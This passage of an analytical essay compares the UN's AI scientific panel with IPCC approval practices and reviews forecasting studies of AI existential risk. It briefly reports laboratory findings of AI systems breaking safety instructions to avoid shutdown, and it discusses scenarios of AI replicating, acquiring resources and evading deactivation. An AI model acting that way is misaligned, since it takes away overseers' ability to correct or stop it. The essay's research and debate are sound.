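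The members write that the risk of loss of control "grows significantly" as people grant AI systems more agency. They do not mention any division among experts, including the three groups that Bengio's other report described in January 2025.

The chapter on gaps does not fill this hole. It covers seven areas in which the panel "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions":

- productivity and economic growth
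- the labour market
- malicious use of chemical and biological technologies
- the environment
- the AI supply chain
- how well governance instruments work
- effects on individuals and societies

The members treat all seven mainly as cases of missing or uneven evidence. That approach suits questions that better measurement would answer, such as how much water data centres use. It would work less well for loss of control, which is not among the seven, because experts can draw opposite conclusions from the same laboratory results. On that question, readers need each side's reasons.

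The panel also had trouble avoiding policy advice. In June the Indian delegate warned it against policy prescription, while the Chinese delegate hoped for recommendations that would be "practical, effective, and actionable". Bengio told the meeting that the panel makes no recommendations because doing so would quickly politicise it. Yet the members write that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems, and that "the most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating the design of the systems that spread it. They also call a UN-based platform a promising place for developers, governments and scientists to talk.

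Many readers would agree with all of this, but a government that opposes a UN role in AI can now quote the panel's text to support its suspicions.

### The argument over "apocalyptic" rhetoric

On 21 September 2026, Barral, Ressa and Bengio criticised alarmist talk about AI on the sidelines of the General Assembly in New York. Coxon had made his statement earlier that month. A research engineer who left Google DeepMind in July had said it might already be "too late to avoid" AI eradicating humanity.

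The Straits Times quoted Ressa as saying that people treat AI risk either as "killer robots" or as something that "doesn't really matter", when the truth is "far more nuanced". Bengio's objection was partly tactical, because if one side shouts very loudly, the other can too. He called for a rational global discussion that includes both the uncertainty and the severity of the risks.

Ressa had sounded less restrained in July, when she said in a United Nations (2026) press release for the report's launch that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were "too high". That is a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, which evidence alone cannot settle. In the same release, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN official who coordinates the secretariat, described the realities in the report as "independently verified". But the panel summarised existing research, and in its account of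 its work it mentions no attempt to verify the results.

A complaint about tone is not evidence of whether Coxon is right. Part of what he said, that developers' staff believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, is a claim about current fact that a survey of those staff could test, though whether AI could do so is a forecast.

Bengio's distinction between what scientists know and what they can "plausibly extrapolate" is more helpful, because the panel could apply it sentence by sentence. For example, the executive summary reports the laboratory finding that some AI systems break safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and next to it describes what such behaviour could mean for oversight. A reader has to notice the word "may" to tell the finding from the extrapolation. If the panel labelled extrapolations and put rival ones next to each other, it would document much of the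 disagreement. It would also have to make clear that an extrapolated danger can still be serious.

### One scientist at the head of two reports

Bengio's position in both projects has practical advantages. The UN panel had three months to work and could draw on a recent synthesis of much of the same evidence. Ressa told the General Assembly that the panel had "relied upon" this synthesis for the impacts and risks of AI. The members cite its 2026 edition in at least seven places, on subjects including mathematical ability, the evidence dilemma and the misuse of open models. The British delegate had asked how the panel would avoid duplicating the earlier work, and a co-chair who knows both texts well can help prevent duplication.

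The disadvantage is that agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it seems. An adviser who finds the evidence dilemma in both may think that two bodies identified it independently, but the UN panel cites the other report for it. A panel that relies on the earlier report is also less likely to notice any mistakes in it. And because Bengio helps lead both international assessments, people who distrust his views on AI risk cannot turn to one as an alternative to the other.

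His influence on the UN text has limits, though. He is one of forty members, shares the chair with Ressa and cannot settle the wording. The panel also gives much more space than his other report to subjects such as children's rights and the thousands of languages that AI systems serve badly. If he had copied his other report, the UN text would probably have described the three groups of experts on loss of control, which would have improved it. The panel could reduce the overlap by going back to the original studies wherever it now cites the other report.

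### The first full report

The panel plans thematic briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work. It may add others on the use of AI in areas such as space, the courts and financial markets. Its next annual report is due at a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. Bengio has said the panel may set up a way to consult outside experts before then. He also asked governments to pay for more in-person meetings, since the panel depends on voluntary contributions. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, supported the first report.

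The resolution allows the General Assembly to reconsider the panel's terms of reference during a wider review of digital policy, in the session that opens in September 2027. Government delegates cannot edit the panel's reports, but they will have its first full report when they decide whether and how the panel should continue.

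## Climate assessment: what happens when governments approve every line

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Government delegates edit the short summaries that most readers rely on, and all 195 member governments have to agree on every line. Neither AI report works this way, but people who design AI assessments often look to the IPCC as a model.

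### How a report reaches the delegates

Every five to seven years, the IPCC has hundreds of experts, many of them unpaid, assess the published literature on climate change. It does no research of its own. The experts are divided into three working groups, which cover the physical science, the impacts, and ways to limit climate change (mitigation).

Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. Governments also elect a bureau of experts for each working group, which picks the authors from the nominees and other specialists. Under the IPCC (2013) procedures, the bureau should aim for a range of scientific views, a spread of regions, gender balance and a mix of newcomers and veterans.

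Outside experts then have at least six weeks to comment on the first draft. Governments and experts get at least eight weeks for the second, and governments comment once more on the summary. Afterwards the IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and authors' responses, so anyone can check which objections the authors rejected. Neither AI report has a public record of this kind.

Governments "accept" a report's long chapters as a whole, meaning they find them comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not discussed each line. They "approve" the Summary for Policymakers line by line, and all of them must agree on the wording and graphics. If they cannot agree on a passage, they can delete it, according to *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), a release from the Potsdam climate institute (PIK).

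It is less clear how much power the authors have in that session. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) writes that scientists can veto any change that does not reflect the scientific consensus. The written procedures give them less power, providing only that chapter lead authors "should be consulted" so that the summary stays consistent with the full report. In practice, authors attend the session and explain their findings, and a summary they publicly rejected would be of little use. This usually lets them keep false statements out, though they cannot stop governments from deleting true ones.

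### A fixed vocabulary for uncertainty

The IPCC also requires its authors to state uncertainty in calibrated terms, which have set meanings. When they can quantify the uncertainty in a finding, they use a likelihood scale.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
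| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Where IPCC authors cannot express uncertainty as a probability, they state their confidence in a finding, from very low to very high. They base it on separate ratings of the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the agreement (low, medium or high).

The likelihood ranges overlap, so a finding that authors call "likely" could have a probability of 95%. But a delegate who wants "very likely" cut to "likely" has to argue about a definite figure. Members of the UN's AI panel, by contrast, could all accept that poor risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" without agreeing on a probability.

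### What the delegates cut in 2014

In April 2014, delegates from 107 governments met in Berlin for six days to approve the summary on mitigation. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014), experts and governments had already sent in more than 38,000 comments, and one co-chair put up a meter that tracked words against time.

Some of the haggling was harmless. Switzerland got "focuses on literature" changed to "assesses literature". Saudi Arabia wanted the summary to state that the report recommended no particular goals, which Switzerland thought unnecessary. The delegates settled on a sentence saying that the report assesses options without recommending any.

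The figures on who emits what caused far more trouble. The draft sorted countries into four income groups and showed that emissions from industrialised countries had flattened over the previous decade, while those from upper-middle-income countries had grown rapidly. Citing people close to the talks, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, reported that Saudi Arabia objected to the groups, with support from India, Egypt, Venezuela and others.

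Emerging economies worried that the figures would weaken their position in negotiations before the 2015 Paris climate conference. Another argument, a technical one, against grouping countries by income was that countries with similar incomes differ widely in their emissions. With time running out, the delegates removed the material altogether, as Pidcock (2014) recounts in *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics*.

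The section on international cooperation also lost text. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the underlying chapter, complained that governments treated any text that conflicted with their negotiating positions as unacceptable. The working group's three co-chairs replied in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2* (2014) that the authors had agreed to the final summary and that the deletions had not affected the chapters.

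Stavins and the co-chairs could both be right. Nobody has shown that the delegates put a false sentence into the summary. But they removed a trend that mattered greatly for the next climate agreement, and a reader of the summary would not know that anything was missing. In one of three commentaries *Science* published that July, David Victor, an international relations expert, and two co-authors wrote that a few countries can block findings that many scientists consider robust.

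Thirteen objecting delegations put on record their reservations about the income groups that remained in the full report, and Saudi Arabia referred to them again at the IPCC's next session.

### The sea-level range of 2007

Governments do not seem to have caused the IPCC's other well-known distortion. In 2007, its physical science summary projected 18 to 59 cm of sea-level rise by 2100. The range included the expansion of warming seawater, melting glaciers outside the polar regions and the slow response of the ice sheets, but it left out rapid ice movement in Greenland and West Antarctica, which the models could not yet reproduce.

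Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, blamed the emphasis on consensus, which draws attention to expected outcomes and away from extreme ones. In passages reprinted in the online magazine Grist, they noted that rapid ice movement had already affected sea level significantly over the previous 15 years. Yet the new upper bound was lower than the one in the 2001 report, and the stated uncertainty was smaller, even though scientists had just learned that they understood ice sheets less well than they had thought.

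The summary did include the caveat that ice sheets could contribute more to sea-level rise, but people tend to repeat numbers without their caveats. A climate scientist told IEEE Spectrum that Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish author who plays down sea-level rise, focused on the published range, while the warning about the models appeared elsewhere in the report.

Oppenheimer and colleagues thought the IPCC could have asked experts for their own estimates where the models failed. They also suggested shorter reports on single topics such as ice sheets, perhaps from competing teams.

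*A closer look at the IPCC report*, a letter published in January 2008, called several of the critics' statements misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the working group to understate the risk. The caveat in the summary supports the letter to some extent. The range itself is harder to defend, because the working group knew that it omitted a process and could justify the omission only by the lack of a model. The IPCC later raised its projections, as Abraham (2013) noted in *Experts say the IPCC underestimated future sea level rise*.

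### Whether scientists lean towards understatement

Some climate scientists see the sea-level range as part of a pattern. Hansen (2007) recalled that when John Mercer warned in 1978 that the West Antarctic ice sheet could disintegrate, people considered the scientists who called him alarmist more authoritative. Hansen also believed that scientists who preached caution were more successful at getting research funding.

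In *Climate Change Prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued that scientists' errors fall mostly on the low side, a tendency they called "erring on the side of least drama". In their view, scientists value restraint, scepticism and moderation, and a dramatic claim can look like a breach of those norms even when the evidence supports it. Scientists therefore demand stronger evidence for alarming findings than for reassuring ones. The paper cites comparisons of past predictions with later observations, and cases such as ozone loss and the West Antarctic ice sheet.

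The argument is plausible for physical climate science, but it does not establish a uniform bias. Brysse and colleagues also noted a smaller number of predictions that had been too high. Cases picked because the forecast turned out too low cannot show how often forecasts are too low. Oppenheimer co-authored the Brysse paper, so it is not independent support for his earlier one.

The IPCC has also made clear errors in the other direction. Its 2007 report on impacts stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which was far too early. The claim was in a chapter that delegates had not gone through line by line. Criticism of inaccuracies in that assessment led the UN and the IPCC to commission an independent review in 2010.

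The 2014 deletions do not fit the pattern. They concerned which countries were responsible for rising emissions, and neither answer to that question is more alarming than the other. An AI assessment body therefore cannot correct for bias by raising every estimate, and Ressa's description of the UN panel's report as "the floor of our concern" needs evidence specific to AI.

### What approval is worth

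Governments find it harder to dismiss a text that they have approved themselves. Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha (2014), in *Political Implications of Data Presentation*, another of the *Science* commentaries, argue that approval gives governments some ownership of IPCC reports and sets them apart from many other technical reports. They argued this even though the summary of the mitigation report, which all three had helped write, had just lost its figures during approval.

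Governments can still back away from a report they have approved. In 2018 they approved a special report on limiting warming to 1.5°C. At a UN climate conference later that year, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait blocked official recognition of it because they feared their approval would look like an endorsement of the 1.5°C goal, according to The Conversation's *Inside the political struggle at the IPCC*. Their objection suggests that approval carries some weight. The report made headlines around the world and increased the pressure for faster emission cuts, so line-by-line approval does not always produce a bland text.

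The second defence is that the chapters remain the authors' responsibility. The income groups and the findings on international cooperation survived there. But the mitigation summary ran to 33 pages and the full report to over a thousand, by Third World Resurgence's count, and few ministers will search the long version for something they do not know is missing. Under the procedures, authors also can make substantive changes to the chapters after governments have accepted them only to bring them into line with the summary, although they must list those changes in writing.

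Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the co-chairs in Berlin, compared scientists to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators. Someone still has to choose what goes on the map, and the delegates in Berlin were fighting over that choice.

### The fight over the calendar

Since 2024, governments have fought over the IPCC's publication dates as well as its wording. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, says governments usually approve a timetable in "a matter of minutes". Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reported that they had failed to agree on one for the seventh assessment at six sessions in a row, most recently in Addis Ababa in October 2026.

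IPCC member governments disagree about whether all three working group reports should appear before they review progress under the Paris Agreement in November 2028. The scientists in charge proposed to finish by September 2028, but India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and Kenya want more time. The slowest of the four options to emerge in Addis Ababa would put the mitigation report in July 2029, according to *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026).

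Each side accuses the other of playing politics. Joyce Kimutai, a climate scientist who represents Kenya, told Reuters that a very quick process "wouldn't be inclusive", because researchers in poorer countries struggle to publish in time or get leave for unpaid IPCC work. Lisa Schipper, an IPCC editor, said some countries were using the debate as a "stalling tactic". Both remarks appear in *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026).

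Opposition from the poorest countries weakens the case for delay. Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026) reported that the group of least developed countries wants the reports in time for the review, and that Zambia suggested protecting participation by other means, such as reviews that do not overlap. Whatever the motives, a government can keep a finding out of a negotiation by delaying the report, even if the text stays the same.

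The dispute also came to include money. On 4 December 2026, governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but postponed a decision on the report timetable until a March meeting in Singapore, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026). The IPCC announced that its work could continue, but Vautard called the announcement "optimistic", even "misleading", because the work would continue under very difficult conditions, as quoted in Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

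The United States, until then the biggest funder, was no longer taking part. Its delegates had already stayed away from a session in China that opened in February 2025. In January 2026, President Trump ordered a withdrawal from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC. The White House said many of them promoted "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs", according to JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026).

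The American government thus gave up its say over every line of the IPCC's summaries. A few weeks later it declined to support Bengio's report, and it seems doubtful that giving it the same say over that report would have kept its support.

### What designers of AI assessments took from the IPCC

In July 2024, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative held a workshop on how to assess AI risks internationally. Drawing on that workshop, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) concluded that no single body could be both fast enough to keep up with the technology and inclusive enough for governments to accept its findings, and proposed two bodies instead.

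The UN would run a broad assessment over several years, with governments closely involved as in the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI, under a separate host such as the OECD or the network of national AI safety institutes. The two projects could share some advisers and staff, but close ties might slow the scientists down or make the UN assessment less inclusive.

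Pouget and colleagues warned against a scientist-led process under the UN because it might dilute the material on risk and still lack the legitimacy that governments can give. The UN then created roughly such a process, so AI now has two assessments written by scientists but no government-approved one. After the IPCC's last three years, the lack of government approval looks less like a mistake than it would have in 2024.

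Bommasani, an AI researcher at Stanford, would leave governments out and give the job of building agreement to NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that drew over 16,000 people in 2024. He argues that Bengio's report records where experts already agree, but that nobody organises them to reach agreement. He suggests starting small, with a standing working group, a track for papers on policy, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference.

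Bommasani's sample questions are well chosen because evidence can change people's minds about them. They include which tests of AI models count as state of the art and whether the computing power used to train a model is a good trigger for regulation. But researchers who expect AI to replace all human labour within a few years will not settle their differences at a conference with those who consider it a normal technology. Bommasani acknowledges that division but thinks the two camps could still agree on better measurements.

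The weak point is industry influence. NeurIPS depends heavily on AI companies for funding, and many of its participants work for them. Bommasani believes the conference could manage this much as it handles conflicts of interest in peer review. But those rules work by keeping reviewers away from their colleagues' papers, which helps little when the sponsors and a large part of the audience have a stake in the same answer.

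Interested parties can also influence an assessment before drafting begins. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) draw on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the likelihood and severity of harms such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. They found that the technical questions could not be cleanly separated from who builds and checks the models. They call for independent evaluation, tiered disclosure, and institutions that keep the models up to date.

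Without such safeguards, a developer or a state could press for favourable assumptions or withhold data that would contradict them. Delegates could then review the resulting summary line by line and find nothing to object to.

### Where the analogy breaks down

The IPCC's minimum review periods add up to 22 weeks, which is longer than the UN panel took for its entire preliminary report. If the trend the panel cites continues, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would roughly double in that time. Approval takes much less time than review. The IPCC allows five to seven working days to approve its shortest summaries along with the longer report behind them. Governments could in principle approve ten pages on AI every year if they had enough delegates who understand the subject and could agree on a date.

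Secrecy is a harder problem. IPCC authors work mainly from published research, and may use unpublished material only if reviewers can see it. If an AI report followed that rule, companies would have to show their internal safety tests to reviewers from around the world, including some from rival states, before the report could use them. Most companies would refuse, so the authors would have to leave out some of the best evidence on the newest systems.

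The immaturity of the theory matters most. In 2007, climate scientists could calculate how much seawater expands as it warms but not how fast an ice sheet breaks up, and their summary misled readers on the part they could not calculate. Many questions about future AI risk resemble the ice-sheet question. Jackson and colleagues explain that standard methods from nuclear and aerospace engineering assume that people can list in advance the ways a system might fail, which nobody can do for general-purpose AI. Bommasani also notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, which people seeking consensus tend to play down.

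The confidence scale would be easier to adopt for AI than the approval session. If the UN panel's members had been required to rate evidence and agreement separately, they might have had to add "low agreement" to their sentence on the growing risk of losing control of AI.

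## Bringing opposed forecasters together

The UN panel gave no probability of catastrophe, but researchers who study forecasting start by asking people for one. They then bring together people whose answers are far apart to see whether argument narrows the gap. One research group tried this on AI risk in 2022 and again in 2023, and the gap hardly narrowed either time. The second attempt was more useful because the participants also had to say what would change their minds.

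### The 2022 tournament

In June 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, opened the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasting in earlier tournaments. The others were experts on threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants deliberated in four stages over four months. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the incentives favoured both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

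By the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For the broader risk of an AI catastrophe, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group had materially changed the other's views.

Some readers blamed the tournament's format. In *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. McCluskey had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and he thought the participants had tried to persuade each other on too many questions. Alexander suspected that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about extinction before.

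A later survey of AI experts fits Alexander's suspicion. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. But a survey cannot show whether reading the arguments made people worry, because people who already worry may be more likely to read them.

### Eight weeks of argument

The institute's next project, an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, was partly a test of these complaints. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited eleven "sceptics" and eleven "concerned" participants (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The sceptics had all put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament and given good reasons. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew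 AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended some of them, and the organisers found others through a wider search.

Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the human population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

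The sceptics first read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be decisive, along with other material on AI risk. Most of them also attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The organisers moderated about 35 of these calls, started forum threads on the main disagreements, and stepped in when an exchange became combative.

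The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics also had the extra reading and access to the specialists, so the project tested more thoroughly whether they would change their forecasts than whether the concerned group would.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
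|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Little of even this small convergence came from the arguments. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Only one cited a better understanding of a historical comparison, namely how often other species died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

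### Whether each side understood the other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The first was that the two sides had not engaged enough or did not understand each other. They tested this by asking everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side and comparing the answers.

Each group's summary of the other side's arguments closely matched the arguments that side gave. The concerned group correctly reported the sceptics' view that many things would have to go wrong together, that killing everybody is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The sceptics correctly named fast progress, commercial pressure to cut corners, and the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals their builders intend (alignment). They also named instrumental convergence, the idea that gaining resources and avoiding being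 switched off would be useful to systems with very different goals.

But each group's summary of the other's arguments had gaps. The concerned group's list of sceptical arguments omits the sceptics' own claim that 2100 is too soon for AI dangerous enough to cause extinction, although timing turned out to be one of the main sources of disagreement. The sceptics' summary omits the concerned group's argument that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

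The organisers also judged for themselves how well each side understood the other. They did not ask participants about this during the project, and some said unprompted that the other side had not understood them. A stricter test would let each group mark the other's summary of its case. Even so, these sceptics had very likely met the arguments. The median sceptic spent the equivalent of two working weeks on them and changed their forecast by 0.02 percentage points.

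### Looking for events that would change minds

The second explanation was that the two sides expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, they should agree more once they knew what 2030 looked like.

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Every two weeks the organisers turned roughly eleven of them into precise questions, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. Four questions got about an hour. For each one, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and their forecast of catastrophe if it did. The organisers then worked out what the forecast had to be if the event did not happen.

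The medians below come from five of the questions about events by 2030. For comparison, the groups started at 25% and 0.10%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: concerned | Chance of the event: sceptics | Forecast if it happens: concerned | Forecast if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
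| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.20% |
| Most people who have thought carefully accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.10% |

Each group would learn most from a change of mind among people it already trusted, who were alignment researchers for the concerned group and superforecasters for the sceptics. The median sceptic would not change their forecast at all if alignment researchers became less worried. This was probably because participants assumed that people who reasoned well would change their minds only for a good reason, not because they planned to copy their peers. They did not make the same assumption about the other side.

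This is awkward for assessment bodies, which often report what "experts" believe. Readers have little reason to change their minds if those experts come from the opposing side.

Some popular topics did not work as cruxes. The median person in each group would not have changed their forecast of the risk if American economic growth averaged 4% a year until 2030, or if the law required AI systems to be tested before release. Ten participants thought world economic growth of more than 15% a year by 2070 would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four saw no effect.

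### The arithmetic of a crux

The arithmetic makes it harder than it sounds to find a question whose answer, once known, would bring the two sides together.

Rosenberg and colleagues use two examples to show how far a good crux would move a forecast. In the first, a concerned person puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. If an event with a 20% chance happens, she will lower her estimate to 6.2%, and if it does not, she will raise it to 29.7%. In the second, a sceptic starts at 1%. If an event with a 20% chance happens, he will raise his estimate to 3.37%, and if it does not, he will lower it to 0.41%. For at least half of the concerned forecasters and at least half of the sceptics, the best question was about as informative as in these examples.

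Suppose both people have the same event in mind, one that reassures her and worries him. Their forecasts are now 24 points apart.

- If the event happens, the gap will be 6.2 − 3.37 = 2.83 points.
- If it does not, the gap will be 29.7 − 0.41 = 29.29 points.
- The expected gap is 0.2 × 2.83 + 0.8 × 29.29, which is 24 points again.

So a question that could almost end their disagreement leaves it, on average, exactly where it was. The reason is general. Anyone with consistent beliefs already holds the weighted average of the forecasts they might hold later: 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 is 25. If two people weight the outcomes equally, the difference between their averages cannot change. It makes no difference how strongly either of them would react. (This is the signed gap, her forecast minus his. If an answer could make him the more worried of the two, the plain distance between them would grow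 on average.)

The gap can shrink in expectation only if they also disagree about how likely the event is. The next table keeps her probability at 20% and varies his, with the reactions to each answer fixed, so his starting forecast changes slightly. The expected gap uses the geometric mean of their odds as a compromise between their two probabilities, as Rosenberg and colleagues do.

| His probability for the event | Gap now | Expected gap afterwards |
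|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24.4 points | 26.6 points |
| 20% | 24.0 points | 24.0 points |
| 50% | 23.1 points | 20.5 points |

In the last row, he thinks news that would reassure her is more likely than she does. At the compromise odds, it has a one-in-three chance, and her average forecast falls to about 21.9%. In the first row, he thinks such news is less likely than she does, and her average forecast rises to about 27.3%.

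The question about alignment researchers is a real example of the first row. The concerned group gave a 20% chance that these researchers would change their minds, and would welcome it if they did, while the sceptics gave it 3% and did not care. It was the worst question in the set for bringing people together, and would widen the median pair's disagreement by about 10%.

### The best question they found

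To rank the cruxes, Rosenberg and colleagues did not use plain percentage points, because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. Their measure asks how much each person would gain in forecasting score by adopting the other's view, if the other were right. The score is logarithmic, so it heavily punishes anyone who gave a very low probability to something that happened. For two people with probabilities *a* and *b*, the two gains add up to

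(*a* − *b*) × (log odds of *a* − log odds of *b*),

where the odds of *a* are *a* / (1 − *a*). A crux is good if this number will, on average, be smaller once the answer is known.

The most promising question concerned METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. Participants predicted whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise effective strategies for replicating on their own, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. Of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, one of the two versions of this question was the best at reducing disagreement for 49, while the runner-up was best for only seven.

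In the median pair, "Blake" was a sceptic at 0.2% and "Yael" a concerned participant at 22.9%.

| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Forecast of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Forecast of catastrophe if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% |

The compromise between 15% and 31.5% is about 22%. With 22% as the weight, the logarithmic measure falls from 1.135 to 1.074, a cut of 5.35%. This is the study's best result, reported in its abstract as "about 5%". Rosenberg and colleagues express it as a fall from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points. Averaging the gaps directly in percentage points gives 21.7, a slightly smaller fall.

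Blake's forecast would barely change whether or not evaluators had found the dangerous abilities by 2030, while Yael would be noticeably less worried if they had not. If they had, the two forecasts would be about 30 points apart, further than before. Using Blake's 15% probability that the abilities will be found, the gap would be expected to shrink to about 20.9 points, but using Yael's 31.5%, it would not be expected to shrink at all. It is therefore mainly Blake, the sceptic, who expects the crux to bring them together, because he thinks Yael's worry will turn out to be exaggerated.

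People in the concerned group disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. Some would worry more, because dangerous AI had arrived sooner than they expected. Others would worry less, because evaluators good enough to detect dangerous abilities might also help contain them.

The deadline is 31 December 2030. The laboratory cases of shutdown avoidance in both international assessments resemble part of the third condition, but the question requires success outside the laboratory, as well as replication and acquiring resources. One sceptic, "James", pointed out that models might meet the conditions "only barely". The two sides could therefore dispute the answer, so an assessment body using this crux would need to agree on a threshold before the results came in.

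The 5% figure is small, but no single question could have achieved very much. A sceptic whose forecast is 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of it ever rising above 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly argues that if two people could expect one question to settle most of their disagreement, they would already disagree less. A combination of these events could matter much more, but participants did not forecast what they would think if several happened together.

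A better reason to be careful with the figure is that people may not know how they would react. One question described a hypothetical in which AI systems killed people in two separate incidents, the second worse than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise their forecast to 37%. After about an hour, the median answer was 17%, below where the group had started. Concerned participants also often said that new AI policies would not change their forecasts much, but several then changed them because of policymakers' attention to AI that same spring.

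### Agreement about the long run

The third explanation was that the two sides had different expectations for the more distant future, though they agreed on more than the headline numbers suggest. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group.

The two groups disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median year for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, and three of the eleven sceptics said it would never happen. Sceptics expected robots to lag behind software, some important tasks to keep needing people, and companies or governments to hold powerful systems back. They also saw no strong reason why an AI system would develop goals that required everyone's death, while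 the concerned group thought many goals would lead to that outcome.

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and average well-being falling below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| When one of these outcomes first happens because of AI | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
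| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

These are medians for separate questions, so they do not add up to 100%. In the last row, the median concerned participant put the chance of disaster over the next thousand years at 40%, and the median sceptic put it at 30%.

If an assessment body wrote that both camps see roughly a one-in-three chance of severe harm from AI, the statement would be true but would hide large disagreements. That figure combines extinction with much milder disasters, and the camps were still far apart on extinction. The median probability that AI would deliberately cause it by 2100 was 12% in the concerned camp and 0.02% among the sceptics. The sceptics were more worried about a large fall in well-being through human misuse of AI, at 4% against 2%. Agreement on the total is also of little use for policy in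 the coming decades if one side expects the danger before 2100 and the other mostly after it.

### Disagreement about what counts as evidence

The last explanation was that the two groups reason differently about any unusual event. Rosenberg and colleagues base this on their reading of the discussions, so it is less firmly established than the forecasts. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. They multiplied the probabilities of the steps needed for everyone to die, and got a small number. A concerned participant, "Teshi", said her side instead multiplied the probabilities of the steps needed for survival. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether extinction or survival alongside smarter machines was the extraordinary claim.

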